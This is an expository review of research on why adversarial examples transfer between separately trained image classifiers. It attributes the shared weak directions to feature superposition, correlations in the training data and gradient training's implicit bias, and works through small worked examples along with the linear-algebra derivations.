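Two networks trained on the same images start from different random weights and end up with different internal values, so if they have the same weak points, training must have given them something in common that doesn't depend on those values. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggest that the networks arrange their features in similar ways relative to one another. A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its internal space. Networks often use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions, so some of these directions must overlap. On this account, correlations in the training data determine which features overlap, and the overlaps create the weak points.

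### Three classes in two dimensions

Overlap causes interference, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a readout of one feature also picking up other features in the same input. Suppose a layer stores each feature i by adding its strength aᵢ times a direction vᵢ of length 1. Reading feature j along its own direction gives

aⱼ + sum of aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ) over all other features i

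The first term is the feature itself, and the rest is interference. The interference stays small on ordinary inputs if few features are present at once, but an attacker can combine features in ways that ordinary inputs don't.

For example, suppose an input has three numbers, which measure the evidence for "cat", "dog" and "frog", and the correct label is the one with the most evidence. A network has to store all three numbers in two dimensions, where only two directions can be perpendicular. The input starts with 0.4 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0 for frog, and all three networks in the table correctly label it "dog". The attacker then raises the evidence for frog to 0.2, but "dog" is still the correct label.

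| Network | Cat direction | Dog direction | Frog direction | New scores (cat, dog, frog) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.54, 0.46, 0.06 | cat |
| Q | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.54, 0.46, 0.06 | cat |
| R | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.26, 0.74, 0.34 | dog |

In network P, the frog direction points partly towards cat and partly away from dog, so evidence for a frog raises the cat score and lowers the dog score. Network Q has the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees and makes the same mistake. In network R, the frog direction is reversed, so the attack strengthens the correct answer.

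Real classifiers have the same shortage of space. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from only 512 values in its last hidden layer.

### The best perturbation in a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack on a network with two linear layers. The first turns the input x into a smaller set of internal values, h = Wₑx, and the second turns these into one score per class, z = W_d h. To change the answer from class j to class k, an attacker has to raise the difference zₖ − zⱼ. A perturbation δ changes it by

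(wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ Wₑ δ = g · δ, where g = Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

and wₖ is the row of W_d that gives the score for class k. With a Euclidean budget of ε, g · δ can be at most ε‖g‖. It reaches this limit when δ points along g:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖

The entry of g for input i is vᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ), where vᵢ is the direction in which the first layer stores that input. If every class had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, this entry would be zero for all inputs unrelated to classes j and k. When the directions overlap, changing unrelated inputs can also help the attack. In network P, the best attack from "dog" to "cat" changes the evidence for cat, dog and frog in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.41, so the evidence for frog changes most. In network R, the proportions are 1, −1 and −1.41. The two attacks are perpendicular, although both networks learned the same task with the same number of dimensions.

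Now rotate the internal space by a matrix U, with UᵀU = I, so that Wₑ becomes UWₑ and each w becomes Uw. The new best direction is

(UWₑ)ᵀ U(wₖ − wⱼ) = Wₑᵀ UᵀU (wₖ − wⱼ) = g

Rotation therefore leaves the best attack unchanged, as in networks P and Q. Two linear networks can share a weak direction even when their internal values look unrelated, as long as their feature directions have the same lengths and the same angles between them.

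### Attacking the input and attacking the internal values

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a related result that isn't limited to linear networks. Let the first network compute w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input. The second network uses the representation M⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Mᵀw, where M is any invertible matrix. For an input altered by δ, the second network's output is

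(Mᵀw) · M⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w·φ(x + δ)

which is the same as the first network's. Every attack on the input therefore has the same effect on both.

If the attacker could instead add a change r directly to the internal values, the first network's output would change by w·r and the second's by w·(Mr), which usually differ. If M is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best internal attack on the first network is equally likely to move the second network's output in the same direction or the opposite one. Its effect on the second network is typically only 1/√H as large as on the first, or about 4% for 512 dimensions.

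Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 pictures of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network give all of them a chosen wrong label. In one version they added the perturbation to the pixels, and in others to the output of an inner layer. The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to make them. The internal perturbations mostly failed to transfer, apart from some success at the first layer tested. Using up to seven networks at once to make the internal perturbations didn't seem to help.

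The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget would allow changes of 64 brightness levels, enough to draw visible parts of another object. The high transfer rate for pixel attacks may therefore be weak evidence that small perturbations transfer. But the contrast with internal attacks suggests that separately trained networks can respond similarly to changes in a picture while using different internal coordinates.

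The proof assumes that two networks compute the same function, so it can't explain why separate training runs would produce similar functions. Stevinson and colleagues investigated that question with an experiment on training data.

### Strengthening the correlations in the training data

The experiment used a larger version of the cat, dog and frog task. Each class had its own group of inputs, most of them zero, and the correct label was the class with the largest total. The networks had fewer internal dimensions than classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained them on three kinds of data:

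- **Uncorrelated.** Each input was present or absent independently of the others.
- **Paired.** Each input of one class always appeared together with an input of a partner class.
- **Global.** The classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes often appeared together.

For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random seeds, which gave 45 pairs. They calculated the cosine between every two class directions within each network, then correlated these cosines between the two networks in each pair. A correlation near 1 means that the networks arranged the classes nearly the same way, apart from a rotation. They also measured how often attacks transferred between the two networks. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct label, recalculated from the altered input, stayed the same.

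| Training data | Similarity: 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 98% |

Stevinson and colleagues explain the pattern by the harm that interference between features causes. Overlapping features do the most harm when they often occur together, so training arranges such features to interfere less. With uncorrelated data, many arrangements work equally well, and each network learns its own. In the paired data, partner classes ended up at right angles, but the rest of the arrangement could vary. In the ring data, the order of the classes could hardly vary.

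This is good evidence that structure in the data can cause transfer, because the architecture and training method stayed the same while the correlations changed. A common architecture and dataset aren't enough for attacks to transfer often, since only 5% transferred between networks that shared both but were trained on uncorrelated data. But the two networks in a pair always learned from the same kind of data, so the experiment didn't test how often attacks would transfer if their data had different correlations. The correlations may also have affected transfer rates by changing how fragile the networks were.

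Other tests with this task support the link between superposition and vulnerability. PGD perturbations had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted best attack direction. High cosines are close to guaranteed in a linear network, because PGD follows nearly the same gradient that defines the prediction, but they were about as high after the researchers added a non-linear step to the output. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions and a perturbation budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. Adding classes also makes the task harder, though, so overlap may not explain the whole drop.

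### The same patterns in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary pictures, with a narrow layer just before the scores. For each width of this layer, they trained five networks with different seeds and compared the cosines between class directions as before. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between networks' cosines was 0.99 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.80 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100 it was about 0.9 at every width, and on TinyImageNet it was between 0.90 and 0.99. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. This agreement is unlikely to be chance, so the pictures and labels probably shape how the class directions are arranged.

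The arrangement also predicted how attacks affected other classes. One attack that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Across many attacks on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual effects on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The correlation of 0.89 is high partly because, when ten scores depend on only two numbers, moving those numbers from "truck" towards "car" largely determines how the other eight scores change.

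Even without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the networks used in practice from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The training recipe can therefore change how much features interfere, even when the data and architecture stay the same.

Stevinson and colleagues repeated the image experiments with ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer. For CIFAR-10, the average overlap between classes was almost the same in all three architectures, about 0.6 with two dimensions and 0.12 with ten. This doesn't show that the architectures arrange the classes in the same way, because ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have an average overlap of 0.61 whether "truck" lies next to "car" or next to "frog". They report transfer rates only for the artificial task, and none between different architectures,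 so their evidence doesn't yet explain why a ResNet's adversarial examples would fool a transformer.

An experiment with a vision transformer limits how much the final layer can explain. The transformer was pretrained on about 14 million ImageNet pictures and was nearly 100% accurate after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but the order of the classes in its narrow layer varied randomly between runs. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the usual order reflects which classes a network finds hard to tell apart, and that it disappears when the network no longer confuses them. If adversarial examples still transfer between such networks, the shared weakness must lie in earlier layers.

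Greater overlap between the final class directions didn't make the image networks much easier to fool. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack at 2/255 reduced accuracy to 13.8% with a ten-dimensional layer and 11.5% with a two-dimensional one, although the average overlap was about five times as large with two dimensions. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate before the attack, at 57.6% compared with 89.1%, so the attack ruined a slightly smaller share of its correct answers. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of reduced capacity. But the figures also suggest that overlap between the final class directions isn't the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Interference between features in earlier layers could still matter.

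Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most when a network has little capacity for its task.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, making a network more robust might reduce its superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship in both directions, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. When each feature appeared less often, the networks stored more features per dimension and became easier to attack. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, and an ordinary network they examined had about twice the average interference of a robust one.

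However, vulnerability fell temporarily when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, even though superposition was increasing. Like the contrast between networks P and R, this suggests that vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as on their number and overlap.

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image network, so for ResNet18 Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the values of adversarially trained ResNet18s more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as ordinary pictures, while FGSM examples activated hardly any more. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly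 in ResNet18, so these results can't show that superposition makes it vulnerable. They list transfer among the effects that superposition could explain, but they didn't measure transfer.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to find a network's features, then estimated how many equally used features would carry the same information. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features while deeper ones gained them. A network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases, at least by this measure.

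The two studies estimate superposition differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Adversarial training may also have a more consistent effect on which features overlap than on their number. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports that the features lost in adversarial training had more interference on average than those that remained, and that the remaining ones tended to lie in opposite pairs.

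### Measured similarity is a poor predictor of transfer

If networks share weaknesses because their features are arranged similarly, a general measure of internal similarity might predict how well attacks transfer between them. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with 20 convolutional networks from torchvision. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether images that produce similar responses in one network also do so in another. They averaged the scores over pairs of layers, and in a second version compared only layers at similar depths.

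Neither version had a strong or consistent correlation with transfer. A decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests, did very well for Carlini–Wagner and black-box attacks (attacks that use only a network's outputs). For the first group, 71% of its predictions for untargeted attacks and 91% for targeted ones were within one percentage point. But the transfer rates of these attacks hardly varied, and the tree also received the number of layers in each network, so it may simply have learned the usual rate for each victim. For PGD and FGSM, whose rates varied much more, it did worse than always predicting the average.

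The reported success rates look odd because PGD has the lowest, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool score over 90% even though their very small changes usually transfer badly. The networks listed as most vulnerable also tend to be the most accurate on ordinary pictures. Both patterns would make sense if the figures were the share of altered pictures that the attacked network still classified correctly. The lack of a consistent relationship would remain either way, because swapping successes for failures only reverses the sign of a correlation.

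This result doesn't rule out a link between internal arrangement and transfer. The similarity scores covered a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57, which makes any relationship hard to detect. CKA also summarises how networks respond to whole pictures, and large visible differences between pictures may dominate it. Two networks could score highly and still rely on different non-robust features. Stevinson and colleagues compared the directions of known classes in a network where those directions determine the best attack. For deep networks, researchers would also need to know which pixel changes activate each feature.

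### When gradient training finds the same weak direction

Networks can also acquire a shared weak direction even when they have enough dimensions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) for data that form k clusters, each labelled +1 or −1. Each input has d values, and the cluster centres μ₁ to μₖ all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The networks have one hidden layer with ReLU activations and are trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

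If training reaches a low enough loss, the network goes on to classify new inputs well, but one pattern fools it on almost all of them. The pattern points along

u = y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + yₖμₖ

where each y is the label of a cluster. The attacker subtracts the pattern from inputs labelled +1 and adds it to inputs labelled −1. Its length is at most of order √(d/k), provided that both labels have a reasonable share of the clusters. The same pattern works on every network to which this training can converge, whatever its width or starting weights.

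A linear classifier with the score u·x/d shows why such a small change can be enough. Suppose the centres are exactly perpendicular. An input at the centre of its cluster then has a score of +1 or −1, and the squared length of u is kd. Moving the input by u/k against its label changes the score by

‖u‖² / (kd) = 1

which brings it to the decision boundary. The length of this step is √(d/k). With 10,000 input values and 100 clusters, the centres are about 141 apart, but a step of just over 10 changes the answer. The step moves the input only slightly along each of the 100 cluster directions, and the small effects add up. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU networks are also sensitive to all the cluster directions at once, although they aren't linear.

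The shared weakness comes from the data and the training method together. Frei and colleagues construct a robust network that fits the same data, though gradient training doesn't produce it. It has one hidden unit per cluster, and each unit outputs zero unless the input is close to its cluster's centre. Near any ordinary input only one unit is active, so small changes along the other cluster directions have no effect. With the same 10,000 input values and 100 clusters, an input at a cluster centre has to move a distance of at least 50 before the answer can change.

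When the two labels have the same number of clusters, u points along the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, the same kind of direction that fooled several classifiers in Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiments. The theorem also holds when the hidden layer has far more units than there are clusters, so neither vulnerability nor transfer requires a shortage of dimensions. It covers only two classes, networks with one hidden layer, and a small number of nearly perpendicular clusters. Photographs are much less orderly, and the proof doesn't show whether a convolutional network and a transformer trained on the same clusters would also share the direction.
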